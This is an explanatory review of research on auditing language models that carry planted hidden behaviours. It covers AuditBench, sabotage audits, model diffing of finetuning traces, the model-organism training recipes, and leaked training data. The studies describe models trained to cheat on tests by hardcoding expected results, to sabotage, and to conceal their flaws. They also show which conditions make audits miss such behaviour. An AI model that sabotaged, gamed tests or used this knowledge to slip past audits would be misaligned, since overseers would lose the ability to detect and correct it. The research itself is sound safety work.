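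The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One planted behaviour was cheating on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code. The autoencoder clearly helped the investigator detect a planted hostility to AI regulation. On one model, the investigator detected it in eight of 16 runs with the autoencoder, compared with one of 16 by chat alone and 15 of 16 with the text-completion helper.

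A white-box tool's low score may therefore depend as much on the investigator's skill as on the information in the activations, and a stronger investigator might narrow the gap.

Sheshadri and colleagues argue that the concealment training makes their models more realistic, because a capable model with a dangerous aim would not freely confess. They concede that they planted every behaviour by narrow finetuning, which may leave traces that make the models easier to audit. They do not know which of their four training combinations best resembles a future model, and recommend testing tools on all of them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also scores tools by how much they help an agent, and says it is unclear whether such gains carry over to natural behaviours.

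AuditBench's main score is also limited because it is a hit rate without a false-alarm rate, a problem familiar to anyone who runs detection trials on metal. All 56 models are flawed, the investigator knows that each has a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right.

### Later audits

Treutlein and colleagues made three saboteurs and two benign models from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using real records of work at Anthropic to make the sabotage realistic. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

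The automated auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but those flags were lost when it averaged over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audits would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly sabotaging the company. They acknowledge that they did not train the saboteurs to hide, and that sabotage resembling honest mistakes would be much harder to detect.

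One of the most successful tools on AuditBench is prone to false alarms. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) used several hundred models with planted behaviours to train an add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviour. The add-on often reported behaviours from its training in models that did not have them. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs on the original AuditBench models, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box one. These figures predate the corrected models, so they are not directly comparable with the 58% in the table.

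Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on the open copy of Marks and colleagues' model. It revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, up from two without it. It never revealed the objective behind them, so it would not have succeeded under the original game's rules.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a small share of a model's adjustable numbers on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. They expect a model that already has the behaviour in hidden form to learn it faster. The auditor has to suspect the behaviour but does not need to know what triggers it. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were built from, even though the training examples only resembled the planted behaviours. However, the researchers had selected models that already showed their planted behaviour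 clearly when compared with the ordinary model. They also acknowledge that they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

In the medical study, an automated auditor examined 163 models with planted biases about race, gender or age. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering made the age bias harder to find. When the auditor used chat alone, it did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

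Wang and colleagues chose these biases because a medical model could plausibly learn them in training. They argue that a realistic test model should also keep the original model's abilities and natural style, which most earlier studies had not fully checked. They concede that their measures of realism are only proxies, and that exam questions may not capture the complexity of real clinical decisions.

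## Does planting a behaviour leave marks that give it away?

An instrument that responded to the heat-affected layer beside a machined notch would find notches very reliably, but that would not show how well it finds cracks. Finetuning can leave a similar by-product in a language model, and many of the model organisms researchers use to test auditing methods have one.

### How narrow finetuning differs from ordinary training

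Companies train chatbots on text from across the internet and then on a wide mixture of conversations and tasks. Model organisms usually come from narrow finetuning instead. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) describe several ways this could make model organisms unrepresentative.

Narrow data leaves most of a model's behaviour unconstrained. If a model trains only on cake recipes, nothing in the training corrects it when its answers about tax law become strange. Narrow data can also make its topic too salient, so the model's activations over-represent cakes even in unrelated conversations. Cloud and Slocum also suspect that what a model learns this way carries over poorly to related tasks and changed contexts.

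Password-locked models hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A researcher who had worked on them replied that, in a small experiment, the hiding was more fragile when the team added it by finetuning than when they trained a model from scratch. The researcher guessed that the team's main results therefore understated the number of examples needed to restore a hidden ability by a factor of two to ten.

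The worry about salience arose after Slocum used synthetic documents to plant false facts in models, hoping to test auditing methods on them. The models sometimes mentioned the false facts in only loosely related conversations, which made the test too easy. In an unpublished check, the interpretability researchers Julian Minder and Clément Dumas then decoded the activations into words. The results suggested that the model was always "thinking" about the false facts, even before anyone asked a relevant question. Later models, trained on a mixture of synthetic documents and generic text, still believed the false fact, but it seemed less salient.

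Cloud and Slocum list Marks and colleagues' auditing game among the experiments that salience could affect. In that game, a sparse autoencoder feature led team 1 to the synthetic documents. If the documents made reward-model errors salient in every conversation, that feature would have been easier to find than in a model that had learned the same information from scattered text.

They also give reasons not to dismiss such experiments. When researchers understand a phenomenon well enough, they can use theory to predict whether it will also occur in ordinary training. Some real products use narrow finetuning, as when OpenAI's customers train its models on their own data. A future model that schemes against its developers might also show signs of scheming in its internal activity during unrelated conversations, and a model organism with an overly salient behaviour would then be realistic. One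 reader objected that all training after the first stage is narrow. The reply was that researchers' finetuning is narrower still.

### Reading the difference between two models

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) tested the idea systematically in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They used model diffing, which compares a trained model's internals with those of an earlier or related model to see what changed.

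A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces activations for every token. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through both the original model and the finetuned one. They recorded the activations from the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text, and calculated for each position j

d_j = average over all texts of (h_finetuned − h_original)

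where h is the list of activations at that position. Changes that depend on what a particular text is about tend to cancel out in the average. What remains is a constant shift, which finetuning has added to the activations whatever the model is reading. The researchers then interpreted this shift with three tools.

One is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*. A language model's last step is to multiply its final activations by a fixed table of numbers, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score that is higher the more likely the token is to come next. nostalgebraist applied the same multiplication to earlier layers of GPT-2 and often got sensible guesses at the next token long before the final layer. nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows only some of the information in the activations. It can also fail in early layers.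 In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) got no interpretable predictions from it before layer 21 of GPT-Neo on a sample text. Minder and colleagues applied the lens to d_j, so the top tokens are those that the shift favours most.

Minder and colleagues got better results with Patchscope, a method from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) that uses the model itself as the decoder. The prompt repeats arbitrary words in the form "man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the question mark's activations at the middle layer with a multiple of d_j, and the model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the inserted numbers represent. The example words sometimes leaked into the answer, so the researchers used three sets of examples and kept only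 the tokens that appeared in the results for all three. Another language model chose, from 30 candidates, the multiple that gave the most coherent set of words.

The third tool is steering. While the finetuned model writes an answer, the researchers add a multiple of d_j to its activations at every token, which exaggerates the shift. They use the largest multiple that still leaves the text coherent.

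The results can make the planted behaviour obvious. For a model finetuned to love cats, the top Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered "a cozy cat coffee". A model trained on risky financial advice gave the tokens "stocks", "options" and "investments", and answered the same request with advice to triple the risk.

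### Results on 33 model organisms

The researchers tested 33 finetuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned one of five sets of false facts from synthetic documents, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F and use a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Six had been trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, which also made them misbehave more generally. Another six had learned to give hints about a secret word. The last was the cat-loving model, which had been trained only on number sequences.

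At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the finetuning, depending on the type of model. A language model that was given the finetuning objective judged relevance. Two other language models judged more strictly but also found far more relevant tokens in the difference between the two models' activations than in either model's activations alone.

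To test whether an auditor could use the relevant words, the researchers also gave the readings to an automated agent based on GPT-5. It received the decoded tokens, plus one steered and one ordinary answer to each of 20 everyday prompts. A black-box agent received only ordinary answers to those prompts. Both agents could also send a limited number of their own prompts to the original and finetuned models. Another language model then graded each agent's description of the finetuning from 1 (nothing correct) to 5.

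| Agent | Own prompts allowed | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the readings did better without sending any prompts than the black-box agent did with 50. The black-box agent's best results were on the secret-word models, whose outputs made it plain that they had been trained on a guessing game. When the researchers used a weaker version of GPT-5 for both agents, the share of grades of 2 or more fell to 12% for the black-box agent but was 97% for the agent with the readings. This was a single run, but it suggests that using the readings takes little skill.

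The bar for the 91% figure is low, since a grade of 2 for a false-fact model requires only the rough topic. Under the grading instructions, "business strategy" counts as the rough topic of documents about why productivity rose at Mercedes. An auditor who knew only that a chatbot had been trained on something about cooking would have a good lead, but would still have to find out what was wrong with its advice. The 30% figure comes closer to measuring successful audits, since a false-fact model earns a 4 only if the agent identifies about a quarter of the key facts in general terms or a tenth of them exactly.

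According to the paper's summary, the agent with readings is over 30 times better at identifying specific details. That ratio is unstable because the black-box figure, 1%, is so close to zero. The 1% cannot be a share of the 33 models, since one model would be 3%, so it may count individual runs.

The readings also seem to capture the topic and style of the training data better than its content. In a discussion under an earlier post with the same title (2025), the researchers describe adding the difference from the cake model to the original model, which had never trained on the false facts. The original model then wrote scientific-sounding documents about baking cakes, but without the false facts.

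Auditors do not always have the exact model that was finetuned, so Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison using an earlier version, from before the developer trained it as a chatbot. The difference between the two models now included all of the chat training as well as the planted facts. The agent still did about as well as before on five sets of false facts in two models. The relatively small amount of narrow training at the end had left a more readable mark than all the chat training before it.

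A different kind of tool can also detect the trace. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a method that compares two models using a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The method scored about as well as the best results of Minder and colleagues on false facts and harmful advice, and both methods got perfect scores on the secret-word models.

### Why the shift appears

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting, in which a model learns features of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. If every training document is about cake, the model can improve its predictions by always giving cake-related words a higher probability. The researchers tested this by removing the shift and measuring how the predictions changed.

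To remove it, they replaced only the part of the finetuned model's activations that lies in the direction of d_j:

h′ = h_finetuned + P(h_original − h_finetuned)

P keeps the part of a list of numbers that points along d_j and discards the rest, so the new activations h′ match the original model in that one direction and the finetuned model in all others. The researchers measured how well the model predicted each next token by the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

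The test covered three small models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with results averaged over three sets of false facts. Removing the shift made all three worse at predicting the finetuning documents. It made Qwen and Llama better at predicting ordinary web text, as the overfitting explanation requires, but made Gemma slightly worse.

Replacing the activations in other directions, taken from the difference in activations between two random tokens in chat data, had almost no effect on Qwen and Llama. The effect of removing the shift in those models was therefore not just damage from altering the activations. In Gemma, finetuning had changed the activations so much that replacing them in almost any direction did some harm, so the result for ordinary text is inconclusive. Even in Gemma, though, removing the shift harmed predictions of the finetuning documents far more than the other replacements did.

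A model can lower its training loss by raising a word's probability in every context, if the word is common enough in the training text. Suppose a model raises the probability of "cake" from 1% to 2% everywhere. The loss falls by ln 2, or about 0.69, each time "cake" occurs, and rises by about 0.01 each time another word occurs, because the other words now share 98% instead of 99%. If "cake" makes up 2% of the training text, the change lowers the loss overall. If the trainers add an equal amount of text that never mentions cake, the word's share falls to 1% and the change raises the loss overall. The model then does better by raising the probability only when the context is about baking.

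This explanation fits the false-fact models, but it's less obvious how a constant expectation of cats would help a model predict sequences of numbers. Minder and colleagues ran the causal test only on false-fact models.

They ruled out LoRA as the source of the trace. Most of their models had been finetuned with this method, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. When they retrained three of the models by adjusting all the weights, the trace was slightly stronger.

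### Diluting the training data

If overfitting causes the trace, broader training data should weaken it. The researchers kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. They also measured how strongly each model's answers reflected the planted facts, using multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a test in which the model had to pick the more likely of a true and a false account.

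Adding just 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of documents and web texts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as many web texts as documents, steering barely moved the output towards the finetuning data, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen. Removing the remaining shift from these models harmed predictions of the finetuning documents only about half as much as it did in models trained without web texts.

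Adding the first 4,000 web texts removed Llama's trace almost entirely, but it also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. Belief fell much less in Qwen and Gemma. Using fewer synthetic documents also weakened both the trace and the belief. Some of the improvement in realism may therefore come from planting a weaker flaw, much as a shallower notch gives a weaker signal without being more like a crack.

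When the researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the harmful-advice models' training data, the trace became much weaker, but the models misbehaved only slightly less often. Enough of the trace remained for the agent with the readings to beat the best black-box agent.

Another remedy, which blocks the shift during finetuning, had little effect. The agent's grades changed as hoped in only one of three models. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while keeping the planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues later found, however, that mixing did not reliably make models harder to read.

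### Would a natural flaw leave the same mark?

Minder and colleagues looked for a similar trace of ordinary chat training by comparing three models before and after their developers turned them into chatbots. The decoded tokens and the steered text were no more typical of chat than the comparison readings. The one apparent exception was a position in Qwen where the grader counted seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the circumstance", as relevant. The researchers didn't have the developers' training data and used a public collection of conversations instead, so they could not check whether such phrases were common in the developers' data.

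This result makes it unlikely that every kind of training leaves the sort of readable mark found in the 33 models. But chat training has no single topic for the tools to detect, so we would expect a blank reading whether or not the chatbot had picked up a fault. Testing whether the tools miss natural flaws would require a chatbot with a known natural flaw.

Training on a broad but specialised field falls in between. The researchers examined three models that another team had adapted to interpret biomedical images, food pictures or remote-sensing images. There was almost no trace, but an agent that had the readings and sent no prompts still outperformed the black-box agent with 50 prompts. The advantage disappeared when the agent with the readings was allowed five prompts. It could not send images, so it described pictures in words and asked the models to describe them back, and both models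 gave similar descriptions.

Even narrow finetuning does not always leave a strong trace. Wang and colleagues used Patchscope to measure how natural their model organisms were, on a scale where 100% means that none of the decoded words relate to the planted behaviour. Cake-baking models trained on synthetic documents scored about 75 to 78%. The medical models with planted biases scored at least 98.9%, even though their makers had mixed no other data into the training. One possible reason is that the medical training rewarded only the choice of an exam answer. Constantly expecting medical words would help a model predict every word of a document, but it would not have helped the model choose an answer.

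A low reading therefore does not show that a model has no planted behaviour, and a high one may show only that someone has finetuned it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that comparing a model only with its original cannot distinguish detecting a backdoor from detecting the finetuning, and that activation comparisons fail when the backdoor does not change activations on ordinary text.

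The tools could still be useful for natural flaws that arise through narrow finetuning. A company might train a chatbot on its own sales conversations and unintentionally make it pushy about everything. The harmful-advice models resemble this case fairly closely, because their general misbehaviour was a side effect of narrow data. A flaw picked up from a few thousand conversations scattered among millions is much less like any of the 33 models, and judging by the mixing experiments, it would probably leave a fainter trace.

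## Does a method's score depend on how the behaviour was planted?

The AuditBench results suggest that the same behaviour is easier to find after some kinds of training than after others. But the AuditBench models may have differed in how often they showed the behaviour, and a flaw that appears more often is easier to catch. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues planted each of three behaviours in several ways and, to remove this difference, adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often. Then they tested how well white-box methods could read the behaviour from the activations.

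### Three harmless behaviours and seven recipes

One group of models gives false advice about cakes, such as to put them in the freezer straight from the oven. A second group favours Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and the third mentions submarines whenever the subject is military.

Six of the seven training recipes further train a finished chatbot on demonstrations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The remaining recipe, integrated DPO, plants the behaviour during the chatbot's ordinary preference training. This requires the developer's original data, so the main experiments use OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose training data is public. The researchers repeated its preference stage, which has about 378,000 pairs of answers, after altering or adding up to 2.4% of the pairs. This imitates a developer whose data happens to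 favour the behaviour.

They also planted the behaviours in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They ran OLMo's preference stage on top of Google's finished chatbot, so the integrated Gemma models imitate ordinary training less closely. Extra versions with reshuffled or regenerated data brought the total to 61 models.

The OLMo models in the main comparison mentioned submarines in 75 to 81% of their answers to military prompts, up from 21% before planting. The false cake facts appeared in 23 to 31% of relevant answers and the Italian bias in 9 to 15%, both up from about 3%. On unrelated prompts, no model in the main comparison showed its behaviour in more than 1% of answers. Szablewski and colleagues had a language model guess each behaviour from ordinary answers alone. It usually failed but did fairly well on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers excluded all document-trained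 submarine models from the main results.

### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

The study used the logit lens and steering, both described earlier, and two newer methods. One of these is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. Researchers insert the activations into the oracle's computation and ask it what information they contain.

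Szablewski and colleagues ran 20 prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour through the flawed model and an earlier version without the flaw. They gave the oracle the difference between the two models' activations, and it wrote 50 descriptions for each prompt. Another language model, which had not been told the behaviour, read the descriptions from five prompts at a time and guessed what the training had changed. Judges who knew the answer then marked the guesses. The score is the share of favourable verdicts at whichever of two layers did better. A real auditor would not know which layer to use, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

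The Jacobian lens corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer's activations as if the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens first estimates what those layers do on average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, and h_final is the list at the last layer. Each entry of the matrix J_ℓ measures how much one activation in h_final changes when one activation in h_ℓ changes slightly, averaged over many texts. If U is the matrix that turns final activations into a score for every token, the logit lens computes U h_ℓ and the Jacobian lens computes U J_ℓ h_ℓ. The two agree at the last layer, where J_ℓ is the identity matrix. Because J_ℓ is an average, the Jacobian lens can miss effects that depend on the particular text.

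### How much the recipe mattered

The submarine models give the clearest comparison. For each model, the researchers applied the logit lens to the average difference in activations over 10,000 ordinary conversations, then added up the probabilities the lens gave to words relevant to the behaviour. For the OLMo models, the table shows the best of three layers.

| Recipe | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
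|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed with other data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.1% | left out |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | left out |

The integrated submarine model mentions submarines in 81% of its answers, slightly more than the 75% for the model trained on unmixed demonstrations, yet the lens gives relevant words only a twentieth as much probability in the integrated model. An auditor who had tested the lens only on the model trained on demonstrations would expect it to work far better on the integrated model than it does.

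The order of the recipes also changes from column to column. The most readable cake models were trained on documents, and the most readable submarine model was trained on demonstrations. But many of the smaller figures are probably noise. To estimate the noise, the researchers had the judge for one behaviour score models with a different behaviour. Many lens readings, including the 2.4% for the integrated Italian model, were no higher than these control scores.

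With activation oracles and steering, integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest score in nearly every model family. This fits the idea that ordinary training leaves a fainter trace than a separate planting step. The other recipes rarely kept the same ranking from one family to another. Their rankings were fairly similar between OLMo and Gemma for Italian food but differed considerably for cakes.

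The source of the training data mattered too. The main submarine models were trained on existing conversations whose answers a language model had rewritten to mention submarines. Models trained on conversations generated from scratch were generally harder to read with the logit lens and steering, even at similar behaviour rates. The researchers don't know which features of the data caused this.

Most of these differences are probably not due to chance. The researchers retrained the OLMo cake models twice with the data in a different order, and the scores usually changed little. But most methods scored poorly on the cake models, so their scores had little room to vary, which weakens this evidence.

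Where activation oracles and the logit lens scored above the noise, they did better when the flawed model was compared with an earlier version than when it was examined alone. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders on 12 Gemma models, but only one scored above the noise.

Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and their behaviours harmless. Matching the behaviour rate also equalises only how often a behaviour occurs. Two models can mention submarines equally often, one in passing and the other at length, and this could affect how readable the models are.

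### Copies taught by flawed models

The researchers also made 96 models by distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers. Each teacher had the planted behaviour, and each student started without it. A student built from the same model as its teacher can pick up the teacher's traits through hidden signals in the text, so the researchers paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and vice versa. They chose the amount of training so that each student's behaviour rate roughly matched its teacher's.

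Activation oracles scored 16.3% on average for students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. The students' scores still depended on the teacher's training recipe, averaging 28.9% for demonstrations, 21.7% for documents and 5.6% for DPO. In control comparisons, the judges could give models with an unrelated behaviour scores of up to about 6%, so the oracles found almost nothing in many students of DPO teachers.

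Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easy to read partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style. A student is trained only on its teacher's answers, which express the behaviour in the teacher's usual style. The oracles still read many students fairly well when the teachers had no special training and were only prompted to show the behaviour, although some of these students also showed it more often on unrelated prompts.

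Distillation takes much less compute than repeating a whole preference stage, and the researchers recommend it as a source of hard test cases. Difficulty is the main argument for using these copies, but a copy that is hard to read is not necessarily realistic. The argument for integrated DPO is that it resembles how a flaw might arise in ordinary training.

### Do detection methods keep their order?

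Someone choosing an auditing tool mostly wants to know whether the tool that performs best on one set of models will also perform best on another. The Lottery study cannot answer this, because it mostly scores its methods in different units. It scores the oracles by accuracy, steering by a grade from 1 to 5, and the two lenses by total probability. The lenses share a unit, but they give identical results at the last layer, so they are bound to agree to some extent.

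In the study, which models were easy depended on the method. Integrated DPO produced one of the hardest Italian models for the oracles, but the same model had the highest logit-lens reading in its family, although that reading may have been noise.

AuditBench, from Sheshadri and colleagues, offers better evidence because the same investigator used every tool and the researchers scored every run the same way. The order of the tools did change, since white-box tools beat ordinary chat on document-trained models with weaker concealment training but not on those with stronger concealment training. An average over all the models would hide this reversal, and the winner would depend on how many models of each kind the benchmark contained.

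### Checking that a model is otherwise normal

Training can also damage a model in ways that the behaviour rate does not measure. Wang and colleagues therefore also compare each model organism with its original. They test general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, have a language model grade the quality of conversation, and use Patchscope to look for words about the planted behaviour in the model's activations. For specialised models, they add questions from the model's field.

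They also check whether the model still reasons in its usual style. A judge sees worked answers to school mathematics problems from both models and tries to tell which model wrote a new one. If the judge is right in a fraction d of cases, the score is

naturalness = 2(1 − d), up to a maximum of 1

The score is 1 when the judge can only guess, and so is right half the time, and 0 when the judge is always right.

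Wang and colleagues applied these tests to 80 models from Pando, a suite by Zhong and colleagues in which each model follows a hidden rule about whether to recommend buying a car. Zhong and colleagues had trained the models to answer only yes or no. These models kept an average of 86% of the original model's conversation score, but their reasoning scored only 0.47 for naturalness. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules with DPO, the resulting models stayed much closer to the original on both measures.

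Some of the Lottery models were damaged too. The cake model trained on mixed demonstrations scored 3.9 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 5.3 for the original OLMo. In one example, the cake model repeated itself in response to an ordinary request.

### Prefer DPO, then merge

For their medical models, Wang and colleagues planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, aggressive treatment for young patients, and low doses for Asian patients. Among the models that learned their bias well enough, those trained with DPO kept more of the original model's medical accuracy than those trained on demonstrations, by 10 to 17 percentage points of the original's accuracy.

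Wang and colleagues recommend a version of DPO with an extra term for this. With the ordinary loss, both answers in a pair can become less probable as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. They added −½ ln p(c) to the loss, where p(c) is the probability of the chosen answer, so that training also raises p(c) directly. Without this term, the models gave the biased answer in only about 17% of relevant age and race cases, and many of their responses contained no usable answer. With it, the rate was about 63% for age and 65% for race.

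Their other remedy is to merge the trained model with the original by averaging the weights:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

The parameter q mixes the original model's weights, W₀ (q = 0), with those of the model with the planted bias, W₁ (q = 1). In one age-biased model, the behaviour rate stayed at about 75% when q was lowered from 1 to 0.8, but fell below the researchers' 60% threshold at 0.6 and lower. As q decreased over the full range tested, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's, though some of that recovery may come from settings where the bias was already below the threshold.

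Merging improved the average model only slightly. The combined score for ability and naturalness rose from 0.958 to 0.970 for age, from 0.982 to 0.987 for race and from 0.980 to 0.983 for gender. Most of the improvement had already come from using DPO instead of demonstrations, which scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

### When normal models are easier to read

If damage makes a model organism unrealistically easy to audit, repairing the damage should make auditing harder. Wang and colleagues found instead that repair made auditing with the logit lens easier in both older suites.

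In Pando, a language model tried to infer the hidden rule from ten of the flawed model's decisions and a tool's output. A second language model used the inferred rule to predict 90 more decisions. The logit lens's accuracy tended to improve more in models whose knowledge and conversation improved more with retraining. Changes in these measures of normality explained 25% of the variation in the lens's improvement, beyond what the rule's complexity explained. None of the other eight methods showed as robust a link.

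One model's rule depended mainly on the car's brand. In the six cases where it rejected a BMW, brand words appeared in the lens's top ten 13 times before retraining and 64 times afterwards. Before retraining, the auditor usually concluded that only the price mattered, and its predictions were 56% accurate. After retraining, it usually found that both brand and price mattered, and its predictions were 74 to 77% accurate.

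Comparing each model with its own retrained version controls for the simplicity of the planted rule, which Wang and colleagues found had distorted the raw scores. Simpler rules are easier to guess, and planting them damages the model less. The more capable of the original Pando models therefore seemed easier to audit with almost every tool. They were also easier for an auditor that had no tool and saw only ten decisions, all of which followed the rule, so the models' conversation skills could not have helped it. Once the researchers accounted for how simple each rule was, capability was no longer linked to ease of auditing.

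The evidence from the Lottery models is weaker. Across 19 OLMo models, the logit lens gave more probability to relevant words in models with better general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), better conversation (0.61) and more natural reasoning (0.58). This was true only when the lens was applied to the flawed model alone. When it was applied to the difference between that model and an earlier version, the correlation with knowledge and conversation was weak or absent. Activation oracles showed no positive correlation in either setting.

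The readings were also tiny. The submarine models that were supposedly readable gave relevant words less than 0.1% of the probability, and Szablewski and colleagues had found that readings of this kind were no higher than the noise. The most common "relevant" token was "/sub", which may have nothing to do with submarines. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe explains most of the correlation, because DPO models were both more capable and more readable than the others.

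The Pando result still matters for benchmark design because a model trained to say only yes or no may no longer represent its reasons in words that a lens can decode. Damaging a model organism in this way can make a method look worse than it is, just as leaving a conspicuous trace can make it look better.

### What helped and hindered the clinical audits

The automated auditor in the medical study started with ten of a model's answers, chosen so that it could not identify the biased ones just by looking for wrong answers. It could then question the model for up to 15 turns and ask for the output of a white-box tool. It usually stopped early, after about three turns when it could only chat with the model.

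The racial bias was probably the easiest to find largely because the models' written reasoning often mentioned race. When the race models gave a biased answer, their reasoning mentioned the patient's race 79% of the time. In the gender models, the reasoning behind biased answers mentioned gender 44% of the time, and in the age models it mentioned age only 9% of the time. The researchers had trained the models only on which answer to choose, so the way they reasoned carried over from the original model.

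A single word from a tool could also help or hinder the auditor. For one race-biased model, the Jacobian lens returned "Asians", "dosage" and "minimal" on a question about a dose, and the auditor correctly reported that the model gave Asian patients too little medicine. For one age-biased model, honesty steering made the model mention lithium, a drug that was not in the case. The auditor then suspected a bias towards lithium for bipolar disorder and never tested the patient's age. The auditor's grade fell from 3.1 to 1 out of 5.

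More normal models were not consistently easier or harder to audit. The Jacobian lens showed more relevant words for race-biased models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but fewer for gender-biased models that conversed better (−0.40). Wang and colleagues conclude that their measures of normality predict how much a tool will reveal, but the evidence that they predict the auditor's success is weak. Of the 60 links they tested between a measure of normality and the auditor's grade, only one passed their correction for multiple tests. It showed that gender-biased models that conversed better were harder to audit by chat alone.

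### Leaked training data

A few months earlier, Arcadia Alignment's informal research note *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* had warned that many model organisms were damaged. It tested three groups of models, including some from AuditBench. Most had kept their general knowledge, but many followed instructions less well and predicted web text less accurately than the original models. Almost all also had less consistent preferences when choosing repeatedly between pairs of outcomes.

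The clearest problem was that models leaked their training data. The AuditBench team had planted behaviours in Qwen 3 14B as well as in the Llama models used in its main experiments. Some of the Qwen models had been trained on the synthetic documents about PRISM-4, a fictional model made by a fictional laboratory called Nexus. The Arcadia team collected 18,584 responses from these models without giving them the instruction that they are PRISM-4. "PRISM-4" or "Nexus" appeared in 15.2% of the responses. When asked only to "Imagine a world", one model began describing a world of transparent AI systems and complained about PRISM-4.

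The team examined 300 of the leaks. In 41% of them, the prompt had nothing to do with AI, technology or the model's identity, and about half of those stated the planted behaviour as if it were fact. If the sample is representative, about 3% of all responses revealed the planted behaviour in reply to an unrelated prompt. An auditor could find such a flaw just by collecting enough responses, but we would learn little from this about how to find a flaw that no document had described.

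The Arcadia team also found that one Qwen model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, against 100% for the original model, and sometimes filled the reasoning space with stray foreign words. One of the AuditBench researchers replied that they had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, in a new conversation format, which probably explained the problem. The researcher added that they had hardly used the Qwen models and had based all their core results on Llama. This reply answers the complaint about reasoning well, but it doesn't explain the leaked names. It also means that the 15.2% should not be applied to the Llama models without a separate test.

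Another reader thought most of the evidence of damage was weak. Chatbots often predict web text less well than models trained only to continue text, the loss of general knowledge was small, and a model trained to be poetic would naturally follow precise instructions less closely. This reader thought the main fault was that the models showed their planted behaviours too much, which is a problem for tests of auditing but not for every other use.

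Independent researchers replied that they had found similar leaks in many public model organisms and had turned them into a detection method. They have the flawed model write many texts, then rank them by how much more probable each one is under the flawed model than under a trusted one. The top-ranked texts often reveal the planted behaviour. With this tool, an auditor found the behaviour in 73% of cases on AuditBench and in nearly all cases where the models had learned from documents.

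The group sees this success as a warning about the test models. They expect that future deceptive models would not leak in this way, so their method's high score could mislead people about how well it would work on those models.

### The disagreement over unrelated data

These studies give conflicting advice about mixing unrelated data into the training. Minder and colleagues recommend it because it weakened the readable trace in their models. Szablewski and colleagues used activation oracles to compare mixed and unmixed versions of eight OLMo models. Mixing lowered the score substantially for two models, raised it substantially for two and made little difference for four. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is a particular reason to.

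The two studies held different things constant. Minder and colleagues kept the number of synthetic documents the same and added ordinary text, which often weakened the planted belief as well as the trace. Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour rate roughly the same, which sometimes required more training on the behaviour itself. Their mixed DPO cake model was trained on about 6,750 cake pairs, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed one. The extra training may have cancelled some of the benefit of mixing.

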